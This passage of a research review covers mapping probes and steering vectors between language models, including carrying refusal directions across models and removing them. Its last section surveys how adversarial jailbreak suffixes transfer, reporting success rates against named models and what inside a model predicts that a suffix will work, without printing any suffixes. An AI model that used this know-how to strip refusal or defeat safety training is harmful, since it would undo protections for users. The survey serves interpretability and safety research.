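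They first checked whether the angles agree. Across 207 pairs of models from different families, the CKA between the two sets of word directions rose from 0.50 at the earliest layer to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. But the CKA was 0.64 for the output vectors alone, and 0.57 when they replaced the trained layers of ten models with random ones and kept the output vectors. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the models' vocabularies, and the trained layers add to it.

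### How well a rotation steers language models

For the steering test, Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others that shared no word stems with the first set. They moved each test word's direction across 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, at middle and late layers. To steer the target model, they added a large vector, about as long as a typical hidden state.

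They judged the result by its side effects on 2,499 other words. For example, steering a model toward "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". They corrected for words that respond strongly to almost any steering and for vectors that affect almost every word. They then used a rank correlation to compare the changes with those the target model's own vector produced. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

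| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Linear map fitted on output vectors only | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The rotation's correlation was about 92% of the ridge map's at both depths (0.78 versus 0.85, and 0.72 versus 0.78). This ratio compares two ways of carrying a vector, neither of which perfectly reproduced the native vector's effects, so it doesn't measure the carried vector's strength relative to the native one. Rotations fitted on shuffled words gave correlations of zero or less.

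Transfer between language models worked without the Jacobian lens. Maps that Murphy and Brostow fitted on ordinary hidden states gave slightly higher correlations than the lens did, 0.81 for a rotation and 0.89 for ridge regression. The lens is more useful as evidence about how models use their hidden states, because it relates each direction to its effect on the output. The tests covered only base models and single words, so they don't show whether a rotation would also transfer a tendency such as refusal, which no single word represents.

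### Why a rotation might be enough

Most language models rescale each hidden state to a standard length before a layer reads it, which is a reason to expect a rotation, rather than some other linear map, to connect two models. If a map stretched one direction, the rescaling would also shrink the other directions by an amount that varies between inputs, and the network's later weights, which are fixed, couldn't undo the change. Only a rotation, possibly with uniform scaling, avoids this problem.

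This argument shows that the angles inside a model are not arbitrary, but it doesn't explain why two separately trained models have similar angles. Replacing the rescaling step in a small vision model also failed to reduce the rotation's share of the ridge map's result. Murphy and Brostow suggest that models learn the same relationships between concepts because they learn from the same world, but leave this explanation for future work.

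The ridge map's advantage appears to come mostly from stretching some directions more than others. When Murphy and Brostow combined the rotation with a correction for how much each model's hidden states vary along different directions, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.77, almost as high as the ridge map's.

### From language models to vision models

The same method worked between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took directions from four language models, three of them trained only on text, and rotated them into the vision component of Qwen3-VL 2B, a vision-language model. To change the model's representation of a photo from a dog to an elephant, they subtracted the direction for "dog" from the one for "elephant" and added the result to that representation.

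On full photos, the model named the new object in 87% of tests, compared with 99% when steered with its own vector. When a picture showed a dog on each side and the researchers steered only one side, the model named the new object only on that side in 92% of tests. Without steering, it almost never named the new object, and a rotation fitted on shuffled words never produced this result. The vector also changed answers to questions that asked about the animal's features, such as its appearance, without naming the animal. These answers matched the new object in 74% of cases, compared with 6% without steering.

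Part of the effect comes from the vectors pushing the model toward a word regardless of what the image contains. When the researchers added the same vectors to unrelated photos, plain grey images or blank inputs, the model still named the new object 26 to 38% of the time.

SDXL, a text-to-image model, drew the new object in 55% of images with a rotated vector, 66% with a vector converted by the best linear map, and 89% with its own vector. The researchers added the vectors to the text representation that guides the image, so this is partly a transfer between text systems.

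Both Qwen3-VL and SDXL had learned from images paired with text, which could have aligned their representations with those of language models. Murphy and Brostow therefore tested 19 image classifiers that had learned to sort pictures into 1,000 numbered categories without seeing text. They fitted a rotation using the names of some categories and tested it on others. All 437 pairings of a classifier with a language model showed some transfer in both directions.

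Carried vectors had much weaker effects than native ones. A rotated language-model vector raised the intended category's relative score by 3.1 on a logarithmic scale, which multiplies its odds by about 20, while the classifier's own vector raised it by 13.5. The carried vectors thus had 23% of the native effect, and 20% in the opposite direction. About two-thirds of the increase also applied to closely related categories. The intended category scored higher than all the closely related ones in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. The match between the models is therefore better for the broad kind of object than for the exact one.

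Transfer also depended on what a vision model had learned to output. Image models trained without category labels resembled language models in their ordinary hidden states but not in their Jacobian-lens directions, even after researchers added a simple classifier. A shared representation of images and words therefore doesn't guarantee that steering will transfer.

### Why the best probe is a poor steering vector

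Murphy and Brostow tested only steering. Sadeghi and Becker moved both probes and steering vectors between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B to compare steering with probing. They used different directions for each because the best probe in a model is usually not its best steering vector.

Suppose the first number in a hidden state is the strength of a concept plus some unrelated noise, and the second number is the same noise alone. The probe (1, −1) subtracts the noise and recovers the concept's strength exactly. But examples with and without the concept differ on average only in the first number, so the mean difference points along (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) also changes the second number, which is unrelated to the concept, so at equal length it changes the first number only 71% as much as steering along (1, 0).

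Adding a direction at a higher strength could make up the difference, but it would also disturb the model more. To make the comparison fair, Sadeghi and Becker measured how much each direction changed the model's predictions after 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. They tried six strengths for each direction and estimated its effect at the strength where the average divergence reached a fixed, small value. For each model and concept, this value was the average divergence that the native mean difference produced at a standard strength.

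Steering for truthfulness was successful if it raised the probability of a true answer relative to the best false one. When both methods were held to the same side effect, steering with the best probes had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. In Llama and Qwen, the probes could be applied more strongly before reaching that side effect, but they pointed too far from the mean difference for the extra strength to compensate. Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness changed the model's answers even though it was almost useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60.

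The difference was less clear for sentiment, which Sadeghi and Becker measured by whether the model continued a review with a positive or negative word. The best probes steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two did 27 to 56% better. Much of that gain disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering. In all three models, the best steering directions in those tests still lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did.

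### Reading and steering between the same models

Sadeghi and Becker then used ridge maps fitted on neutral text to transfer the probes and mean differences to the other model, applying the appropriate conversion rule to each. The table shows what fraction of the native probe's advantage over guessing each transferred probe kept, and what fraction of the native steering effect each transferred mean difference kept when the side effects were equally large.

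| Source and target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

The probes kept 81 to 91%, and steering with the mean differences kept 44 to 93%. Steering kept less than the probes in 11 of the 12 cases, with sentiment from Llama to Qwen as the exception. Before running the tests, Sadeghi and Becker had decided to count 80% or more as strong transfer and less than 50% as weak. By that rule, nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between 50 and 80%. In two cases both the probe and steering transferred strongly, and in one only the probe did. They therefore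 describe the result as a tendency in these three models. The 12 cases also overlap heavily, so a peculiarity of one model can affect all eight cases that involve it.

The two percentages measure different things, and AUROC makes losses look small when a probe is nearly perfect. For example, if a native probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and a carried probe loses a third of the separation between the two classes, relative to their spread, the carried probe's AUROC is still about 0.90. That is roughly 85% of the native probe's advantage over guessing. When Sadeghi and Becker compared the separations directly, carried probes kept only 65 to 79%. By that measure, steering kept less than reading in nine cases instead of 11, including all six for truthfulness.

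The maps may also cause some of the loss in steering. They predicted only 13 to 47% of the variation in hidden states for texts about truthfulness and sentiment, much less than for neutral text. The weaker steering therefore doesn't by itself show that the models use these concepts differently.

The gap between probes and steering vectors was clearer for a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker built probes to predict when a model would fail to answer a factual question correctly, and used the corresponding mean difference to make the model say it didn't know. Carried probes kept 89 to 96% of the native probes' advantage over guessing. On questions where the model's wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next, carried mean differences produced 30 to 79% of the native increase in "don't know" replies. The probe kept more than the steering vector in all six pairs, even when the researchers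 compared separations.

A carried vector can steer well without pointing in the same direction as the native one. Sadeghi and Becker carried the sentiment directions from Llama and Qwen into Gemma. The carried vectors were almost at right angles to Gemma's own mean difference, with cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02, yet had 72% and 70% of its effect. Gemma's mean difference separated positive from negative reviews poorly, with an AUROC of 0.63, so most of its length probably lay along directions unrelated to sentiment. The carried vectors lacked that part but aligned better with directions in Gemma that did separate the reviews.

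## How the data behind the map decide what survives

Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on neutral text, and the maps were much less accurate on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment that their tools had to handle. Armstrong and colleagues measured how much the choice of fitting text matters by changing only that text while moving the same tools between the same models.

They used 11 chat models from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral), with 1 to 72 billion parameters. This gives 110 ordered pairs of source and target. They moved three tools between them:

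- The refusal direction came from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The researchers added it while the target answered other harmless requests, and counted refusals.
- The *correctness direction* picks an answer to a multiple-choice question. For each of 50 labelled questions, they subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong answers from the one for the right answer, then averaged the results. The answer that scores highest along this direction is the prediction.
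- The sentiment probe was the mean difference between 50 positive and 50 negative reviews.

They repeated the main tests with five random draws of prompts and never used labels from the target model to build the tools they transferred to it. Mistral 7B refused only 9% of harmful requests to begin with, so they used it only as a source model in the refusal tests.

### The same tools through different maps

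The researchers built the basic map from 5,400 ordinary questions in nine subjects, including law, programming and school mathematics. For other maps, they added unlabelled text of the kind each tool works on: 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests, the candidate answers to 200 questions from each of two tests, or 256 reviews.

The table shows recovery for refusal and for correctness on two tests, ARC (science questions) and TruthfulQA. For sentiment it shows plain accuracy, and the targets' own probes scored 89.5%.

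| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and task text | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Task text alone | 101% | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |
| Ordinary questions and similar text from other collections | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics alone | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random source direction, carried | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |
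| Control: random target direction | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the ordinary questions used to fit the map raised average recovery from 54% to 102%. Recovery was at least 80% in 97% of the 500 runs, and the lowest was 44%. When all the task text was used to fit the map, recovery averaged 102% both within and across model families. Most of the loss under the basic map therefore came from the text used to fit it rather than from a mismatch between the models.

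In one example, a refusal direction was mapped from Qwen2.5 7B to Llama 3.1 70B, and Llama was asked to name three jobs related to computer programming. Llama answered normally when steered with the direction from the basic map. When the map was also fitted on task text, Llama refused, in the same words as when steered with its own refusal direction.

The figures for ARC are large and negative because the baseline is high. Without any direction, the models chose the answer to which they assigned the highest probability and were right about 57% of the time. A random direction picks among four answers by chance, so it is right about 25% of the time, roughly 32 points below the baseline. On TruthfulQA the baseline was only about 38%, and the same controls scored slightly below it.

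ARC also shows that a map can transfer a direction poorly even when it is fitted on text about the right subject. The ordinary questions used to fit the basic map included 600 from ARC, yet the map recovered only 16% of the gain on ARC, with a 95% interval from −23 to 46%. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, but the map was fitted only on questions.

For each target, Armstrong and colleagues measured refusal at the lowest strength at which the native direction made the model refuse at least half of the harmless requests. Recovery can depend heavily on the strength chosen, so they also compared the effects over the whole range of strengths. Recovery was then 67% with the basic map, 95% with task text and 5% with mathematics alone, while the controls stayed at 1 or 2%. By contrast, *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent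 Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reports that random directions changed behaviour about as much as carried ones.

Task text helped less with removing the refusal direction, raising recovery from 71% with the basic map to 82%. The researchers had found the direction at one layer but removed it at every layer, although the best direction may differ between layers. When they fitted a separate map for each layer and removed the direction carried over for that layer, recovery rose to 101% of what the target's own layer-by-layer directions achieved.

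### What coverage measures

Armstrong and colleagues explain these results with a proposition about ridge maps. It assumes that the target's hidden state is a linear function of the source's, plus a constant and random noise:

h_B(x) = T·h_A(x) + b + noise

If δ is the direction in the source model, the native direction in the target model is T·δ on average. The fitted map M only estimates T, so the carried direction M·δ may differ from the native one.

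To see how far off it can be, divide the source's space into perpendicular directions along which the training text varies independently. Let sᵢ be the amount of variation along direction i, measured as the sum of squared distances from the average, and let aᵢ be the part of δ that lies along it. On average, ridge regression multiplies each part of δ by

sᵢ / (sᵢ + α)

before applying T, where α is the strength of the ridge penalty. If the text varies a lot along a direction, this factor is close to 1 and that part of δ survives. If the text never varies along it, the factor is 0. The regression then has no evidence about where that direction leads in the target, and sending it anywhere would only increase the penalty, so the map sends it to zero.

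The *coverage score* c is the length of δ after this shrinking, divided by its original length:

c = √(Σ (aᵢ·sᵢ/(sᵢ + α))²) / √(Σ aᵢ²)

A score of 1 means the training text covers the whole direction, and 0 means it covers none of it. Computing the score requires no labels from the target.

Suppose that δ is (1, 1), α is 1, and the training text has a variation of 99 along the first coordinate and none along the second. The factors are 0.99 and 0, so δ shrinks to (0.99, 0) and c is 0.70. The result points 45 degrees away from δ, and stretching it back to full length doesn't change its direction. If the researchers add text that brings the variation along the second coordinate to 9, the second factor becomes 0.9. δ then shrinks to (0.99, 0.9), which is about 3 degrees off, and c is 0.95.

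The proposition turns coverage into a limit on the error. For any factor f between 0 and 1, f² + (1 − f)² is at most 1, so the lost part of δ can't be longer than √(1 − c²) times δ itself. But T may stretch the lost part more than it stretches δ. The number κ is the largest stretch that T applies to any direction, divided by the stretch it applies to δ, so it is at least 1. The angle θ between the average carried direction and the average native one then satisfies

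sin θ ≤ κ·√(1 − c²)

For the basic map, the average coverage c of the refusal direction was 0.88, which allows an error of up to 28 degrees if κ is 1. Adding 16 requests of each kind raised c to 0.97 and reduced the limit to 14 degrees. Adding all the task text raised c to 0.995 and reduced the limit to 6 degrees. The limit is much weaker for larger κ. With c at 0.88, the formula allows an error of up to 72 degrees when κ is 2, and any angle once κ exceeds about 2.1.

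### How well coverage predicts recovery

Across more than 16,000 runs, tools with higher coverage generally transferred better. The rank correlation between coverage and recovery was about 0.7 for refusal and for both correctness tests, but 0.45 for the sentiment probe. For refusal, the relationship resembled a threshold, as recovery averaged 99% when coverage was at least 0.95 and 4% when it was below 0.8.

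The mathematics map fits this pattern better than it fits the extreme case, where a direction is mapped to zero. Its average coverage of the refusal direction was 0.46, so it kept part of the direction. Recovery was still only 2%, apparently because refusal requires a fairly accurate direction.

Tools with similar coverage scores can transfer very differently. The basic map's coverage was 0.58 for the ARC correctness direction and 0.64 for the TruthfulQA one, but the map recovered 16% of the gain on one and 77% on the other. Coverage also didn't predict which pairs of models would do well with the basic map (rank correlation −0.05 for refusal). A simpler measure, the map's accuracy on the prompts that define the tool, predicted recovery about as well as coverage overall.

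Armstrong and colleagues chose among source models by putting each one's mapped hidden states for ordinary questions into the target and measuring how much the target's predictions changed. When they transferred the refusal direction from the source that caused the smallest change, average recovery with the basic map rose from 54% to 67%. Choosing the best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

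The proposition holds only if the models correspond linearly where the map has data. To test this, the researchers compared ridge maps, which are linear, with *kernel maps*, which can follow curves because they give more weight to nearby training examples. Kernel maps explained only about 5 percentage points more of the variance in the target's hidden states than ridge maps did. Separate linear maps for small neighbourhoods of similar prompts predicted worse than one map for the whole space, and maps for larger neighbourhoods predicted only slightly better than that single map.

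This evidence suggests that curvature is a minor problem, but it doesn't show that the two models contain the same information. Even with all nine subjects in the training data, the linear map explained only 47% of the variance halfway through the models. Under the proposition's assumptions, the remaining variance is random noise, but some of it may be information that the source model lacks.

### Why maps fail on new subjects

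An earlier study, *Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026), concluded that maps work only within one kind of reasoning. It fitted maps for 20 pairs of models on either TruthfulQA or GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. It measured fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the target's average hidden state on the subject being tested. Maps fitted on TruthfulQA had an average R² of 0.34 on new TruthfulQA questions but −3.83 on GSM8K. For maps fitted on GSM8K, average R² fell from 0.26 on GSM8K to −1.73 on TruthfulQA. The same collapse occurred in all 20 pairs, and the study concluded that different kinds of reasoning occupy separate, perpendicular parts of a model's hidden states.

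In their later study of 11 models, Armstrong and colleagues found the same failure across nine subjects. A map fitted on one subject had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that subject and −1.94 on the other eight. But a single map fitted on all nine averaged 0.47, and its R² on each subject was never more than 0.12 below that of the map fitted on that subject alone. When they left a subject out of the training data, R² on that subject was −0.62. The maps therefore failed because they had to extrapolate beyond their training data.

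The combined map's success shows that the subjects don't require conflicting maps. They may still occupy separate parts of the space, because one matrix can map several perpendicular parts if the training data cover each one.

A map can also have a strongly negative R² just because it misses a difference in averages between subjects, without pushing hidden states in the wrong direction. Suppose one number in the target's hidden state averages 0 on trivia and 3 on mathematics, with a variance of 1 within each subject. A map fitted on trivia that predicts 0 for every mathematics problem has an average squared error of 3² + 1, or 10, so its R² is 1 − 10/1, or −9. In the study of nine subjects, a control map fitted on randomly paired hidden states had an R² of −1.44, not far from the −1.94 of maps tested on a subject they weren't fitted on.

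Gorbett and Jana interpreted a similar experiment more favourably. They used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, and fitted maps on Wikipedia articles and film reviews. They gave the mapped lists to classifiers trained on the target's own lists. On news topics, the classifiers were 71–86% accurate, compared with 92–93% on the target's own lists. They concluded that the map is largely independent of the task. But on a collection of questions sorted by type, accuracy fell from 95–97% to 58–66%. Adding 128 examples from that collection to the map's training data raised accuracy to 81–87%, which is consistent with the coverage account.

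Relative representations have a similar weakness, although they use anchors instead of a fitted map. Bakker and Louizos took a safety probe and its anchors from BeaverTails and applied them to another model's answers to Toxic-chat prompts. The average AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.84 when the probe and anchors came from Toxic-chat. The Toxic-chat examples lay farther from the BeaverTails anchors than other BeaverTails examples did, which suggests that the anchors covered Toxic-chat poorly. The probe's training data also differed between the two tests, so the anchors may account for only part of the loss.

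### Carrying a tool or building a new one

If researchers have to run the target model on relevant text anyway, they might build a tool directly in it instead of transferring one from another model. Armstrong and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same text. They built one tool in the target with labels and another without. The tool built without labels used the direction along which the target's hidden states varied most.

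The sentiment rows show the difference in accuracy from the target's usual probe, in percentage points. They come from four of the five random draws, so they differ slightly from the earlier figures.

| Tool and amount of text | Carried | Built without target labels | Built with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 16 requests of each kind | 103% | 92% | 97% |
| ARC, 10 questions | 44% | −76% | 70% |
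| ARC, 200 questions | 88% | −14% | 109% |
| TruthfulQA, 200 questions | 98% | 86% | 101% |
| Sentiment, 10 reviews | −3.6 | −22.3 | −12.7 |
| Sentiment, 256 reviews | +0.8 | −22.3 | +1.6 |

Transferring the refusal direction from one model to another saves no labelling. Anyone who has the 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests used for the map can use the same requests to compute the direction in the target model, as the difference in mean activations. The transfer is useful mainly as evidence that the two models' refusal directions correspond.

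For correctness and sentiment, transferring a direction or probe from the source model can replace labels in the target. The transferred ARC direction did about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions in the target. With only 10 reviews, the transferred sentiment probe was about 9 points more accurate than a probe built from the same reviews with labels, because the transferred probe also drew on the 100 labelled reviews used in the source. With enough labels, building the direction or probe in the target worked as well or better.

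The two reading tools also transferred between chat models and base models. When the data used to fit the map included task text, average recovery was 93 to 101% for TruthfulQA and sentiment, and 61 to 92% for ARC.

### Which layers to match

Armstrong and colleagues usually paired layers at the same relative depth, halfway through both models for refusal and three-quarters of the way through for the other tools. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) provides evidence for this choice. Wolfram and Schein ran 24 models on 2,048 web texts and compared each text's ten nearest neighbours at every layer. Layers at similar relative depths in different models tended to have similar neighbours, while layers at different depths of one model often had different ones.

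For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours. Llama's layer 30 shared none with Llama's layer 10 but six with Gemma's layer 40. Many of the neighbouring texts at the earlier layers ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so agreement between models can reflect superficial features of a text.

Relative depth doesn't always identify the layer where steering works. In Qwen2.5 72B, even the model's own refusal direction had no effect at half depth at any strength tested, but at three-quarters depth it made the model refuse every harmless request. Armstrong and colleagues therefore moved the test to three-quarters depth for this target model.

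In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained a map that learns which source layers to combine for each target layer. It takes a weighted average of all the source's layers, with weights that depend on the input, then converts the result with a linear map and a small neural network. They trained it on about 1,000 prompts for each of 42 ordered pairs of models. The weights mostly matched layers at similar relative depths, but each target layer drew on several neighbouring source layers.

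In 81 to 85% of tests, depending on the models' relative depths, the predicted hidden state was closer to the target model's real state for the same prompt than to its state for any other prompt. With fixed pairing of layers by relative depth, the share was 69 to 76%. Keeping only the most heavily weighted source layer also made the predictions worse, but that test puts the single layer at a disadvantage because the rest of the map was trained on a mixture of layers.

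Learned layer weights had a smaller advantage over relative depth for probes. When Sudakov and colleagues used a target's probe to detect wrong answers from the source's mapped hidden states, average AUROCs were 0.66 to 0.69 with learned weights and 0.65 to 0.66 with relative depth. Learned weights also gave better results for transferring a steering vector that suppresses refusal.

### Stricter and more flexible maps

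A more flexible map did little to make up for missing training data. When Armstrong and colleagues fitted a kernel map on the ordinary questions, recovery of refusal steering was 54%, the same as with the ridge map. ARC recovery rose from 16 to 27%, TruthfulQA recovery fell from 77 to 74%, and sentiment accuracy fell slightly. The clearest gain was in removing refusal, where recovery rose from 71 to 88%. Sudakov and colleagues found that too much flexibility can hurt, since an ordinary neural network that converted all layers at once did worse than their more structured map.

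R² can also make a rotation look worse than it is. Murphy and Brostow steered models successfully with rotated directions, but *Thinking in Different Spaces* concluded that rotations can't connect the models. Its rotations had an average R² of −0.56 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.34 for ridge maps.

The two results are compatible, because a rotation can't shrink uncertain predictions toward the average. Suppose two models' hidden states vary equally, and the rotated states have a correlation of 0.4 with the real ones. The rotation's R² is then 2 × 0.4 − 1, or −0.2, while a map that could also shrink its predictions would have an R² of 0.4², or 0.16. The two maps' predictions point in the same direction and differ only in length.

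A good R² doesn't guarantee a useful intervention either. *Thinking in Different Spaces* also took hidden states from models that had answered a question correctly, mapped them, and blended them into models that had answered it wrongly. This corrected 14 to 50% of the wrong answers on TruthfulQA, depending on the pair of models. These rates are probably too high, because the researchers chose the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths for each pair on the same questions. The correction rate had almost no correlation with R² (−0.07).

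## Jailbreaks that work on models they were not made for

A jailbreak transfer test shows only whether a model complied, so researchers also have to measure the models' internal activity to learn anything about shared representations.

### How reliably suffixes transfer

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models built on Meta's original LLaMA, to find adversarial suffixes. They then tried the suffixes on commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table shows the share of 388 harmful requests that each model tried to fulfil.

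| Model | Request alone | With one suffix | With any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 47% | 87% |
| GPT-4 | 8% | 29% | 47% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 38% | 48% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 36% | 66% |

The last column counts a request as successful if at least one of the four suffixes worked, so it overstates how often a single suffix works. For PaLM 2, a request also counted if any of eight answers was harmful. Still, one suffix raised the share of successful requests for GPT-3.5 from 2% to 47%, although the search for suffixes had not used that model.

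Zou and colleagues suspected that part of this success came from Vicuna having been trained on ChatGPT's answers. Attacks on image classifiers transfer better between a model and one trained to imitate it than between independent models. They proposed testing the idea on models trained to imitate Claude and GPT-4. They also found that some suffixes contained readable fragments of instructions, which could affect any model trained on English, whatever its internal directions.

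Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) then tested suffixes on 13 open models and disputed the result in a preprint, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. In the published version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), they concluded more cautiously that suffixes don't transfer consistently. Developers had trained six of the models for safety with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. On average, suffixes found on Vicuna and Guanaco hardly changed how often these six gave harmful answers. Results varied for the other models, with some suffixes working on Koala 7B and MPT 7B but not on OpenChat 3.5. Two other automatic attack methods gave similarly uneven results.

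The two studies have compatible results but reached different conclusions, mainly because Meade and colleagues tested a wider range of models. When Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original experiment with the original scoring method, they got similar results for the models that both studies had tested. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4.

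A failed transfer is weak evidence that two models differ if the target resists nearly every suffix. Meade and colleagues found no reliable transfer between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. But even suffixes made for the 13-billion version raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points, so there was hardly any effect to transfer.

A model can also refuse plain harmful requests without being good at resisting suffixes. Meade and colleagues trained the Llama 2 7B base model on answers from its chat version. The resulting model refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as models trained with preference optimisation, but suffixes defeated it far more easily. A small model they trained with preference optimisation was just as vulnerable, so that method doesn't guarantee resistance.

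Transfer was still partial and uneven in 2026. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) took suffixes made on three open models with an attack designed for transfer and tested them on seven other models. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Target | Made on Qwen2.5 7B | Made on Llama 3 8B | Made on Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemma 7B | 6 | 10 | 4 |
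| Qwen2 14B | 3 | 16 | 2 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 25 | 47 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 4 | 11 | 3 |

Suffixes from all three sources worked best on Yi, which suggests that Yi is a weak target in general more than that it is especially similar to each source. Suffixes from Llama 3 were the best, or within two points of the best, on every target, even though Llama 3 was the hardest source to jailbreak. The same attack succeeded on 38% of requests to Llama 3 itself, compared with 81% for Vicuna and 89% for Qwen.

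Suffixes developed on Vicuna worked on only 2% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. This is evidence against the idea that imitation alone makes attacks transfer. But OpenAI may have changed GPT-3.5 to block known suffixes, and the two studies used different attacks and scoring, so the comparison doesn't refute Zou and colleagues' explanation of the transfer they found in 2023.

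Some researchers want to use transfer as a defence. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether jailbreaks made for large models also work on small ones. If they do, a small model could help to catch a dangerous prompt before it reaches the large model.

### What a successful suffix does inside a model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for internal measurements that predict when a suffix will work. They used four chat models: Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. For each model, they made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations.

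Let *a* be the model's hidden state at the end of a request, *a′* the hidden state when a suffix follows the request, and *r* the model's refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Three of the measurements are:

- The request's connection to refusal, *a·r*, which is how far it lies along the refusal direction.
- The suffix's push away from refusal, *a·r − a′·r*.
- The sideways shift, which is the length of the part of *a′ − a* at right angles to *r*.

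Suppose *r* is (1, 0), and a suffix moves a request from (5, 2) to (2, 6). Then the connection is 5, the push is 3 and the sideways shift is 4.

The push was the strongest predictor of success in every model except Vicuna, where the request's connection to refusal was a stronger predictor. With the other measurements at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 in Llama 3.2 and by 21 to 37 in the other three models.

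For a given push, requests with a stronger connection to refusal were harder to jailbreak in three of the four models. This makes sense if the outcome depends on where the request ends up. For example, a push of 3 moves a request from 5 to 2, but moves one that started at 8 only to 5. The sideways shift had a smaller effect, which was positive in two models and negative in the other two after controlling for the push.

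The similarity in meaning between two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix made for one also worked on the other. Suffixes therefore don't seem to depend much on the subject of the request they were made for.

Ball and colleagues tested transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes made on Llama worked on Qwen much more often than the reverse. From Llama to Qwen, the push was again the strongest predictor, and a stronger connection between the request and refusal again reduced success. From Qwen to Llama, no measurement was a statistically significant predictor, probably because so few suffixes worked.

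A similarity score alone can't explain this large asymmetry in transfer rates, because nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA give the same value whichever model is the source. Llama 3.2 was more resistant than Qwen, so a suffix strong enough to jailbreak it may also overcome Qwen's weaker safety training. Du and colleagues' results for Llama 3 fit the same pattern.

The evidence that the push causes jailbreaks to succeed is weaker than the evidence that it predicts their success. Ball and colleagues had Vicuna reword each request ten times. Wordings that lay further along the refusal direction were jailbroken less often, but the correlations were only −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2. When they varied the push in newly made suffixes for Llama 3.2, the success rate, originally 1.4%, ranged from 0.9% to 2.1%. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports a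 correlation of 0.94 between a model's average position along a refusal-related direction and the success of attacks across its operating states, but this doesn't establish a cause either.

These results connect jailbreaks with refusal directions, but they don't show that two models share the same direction. Ball and colleagues found a separate refusal direction in each model and did not apply one model's direction to another. A suffix could reduce refusal in both models by changing different internal features and still shift each model's activations along its own refusal direction.

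### Do similar models fall for the same jailbreaks?

Angell and colleagues directly measured how similar the models were. They studied 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and had each model answer every prompt ten times. GPT-4o mini scored each of the roughly two million answers from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was.

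Angell and colleagues defined a prompt's *strength* on a model as its average score over the ten answers, and its *success* as the highest of the ten scores. If a model refuses nine times and gives one answer that scores 0.8, the prompt has a strength of 0.08 but a success of 0.8. They counted a prompt as successful on the target if its success was at least 0.5.

They then computed an AUROC for each of the 380 ordered pairs of models. Here, the AUROC is the chance that a prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than one that fails on the target. They averaged the AUROCs for the two directions of each pair, because their similarity score is the same in both directions. This average can't show asymmetries like the one between Llama 3.2 and Qwen.

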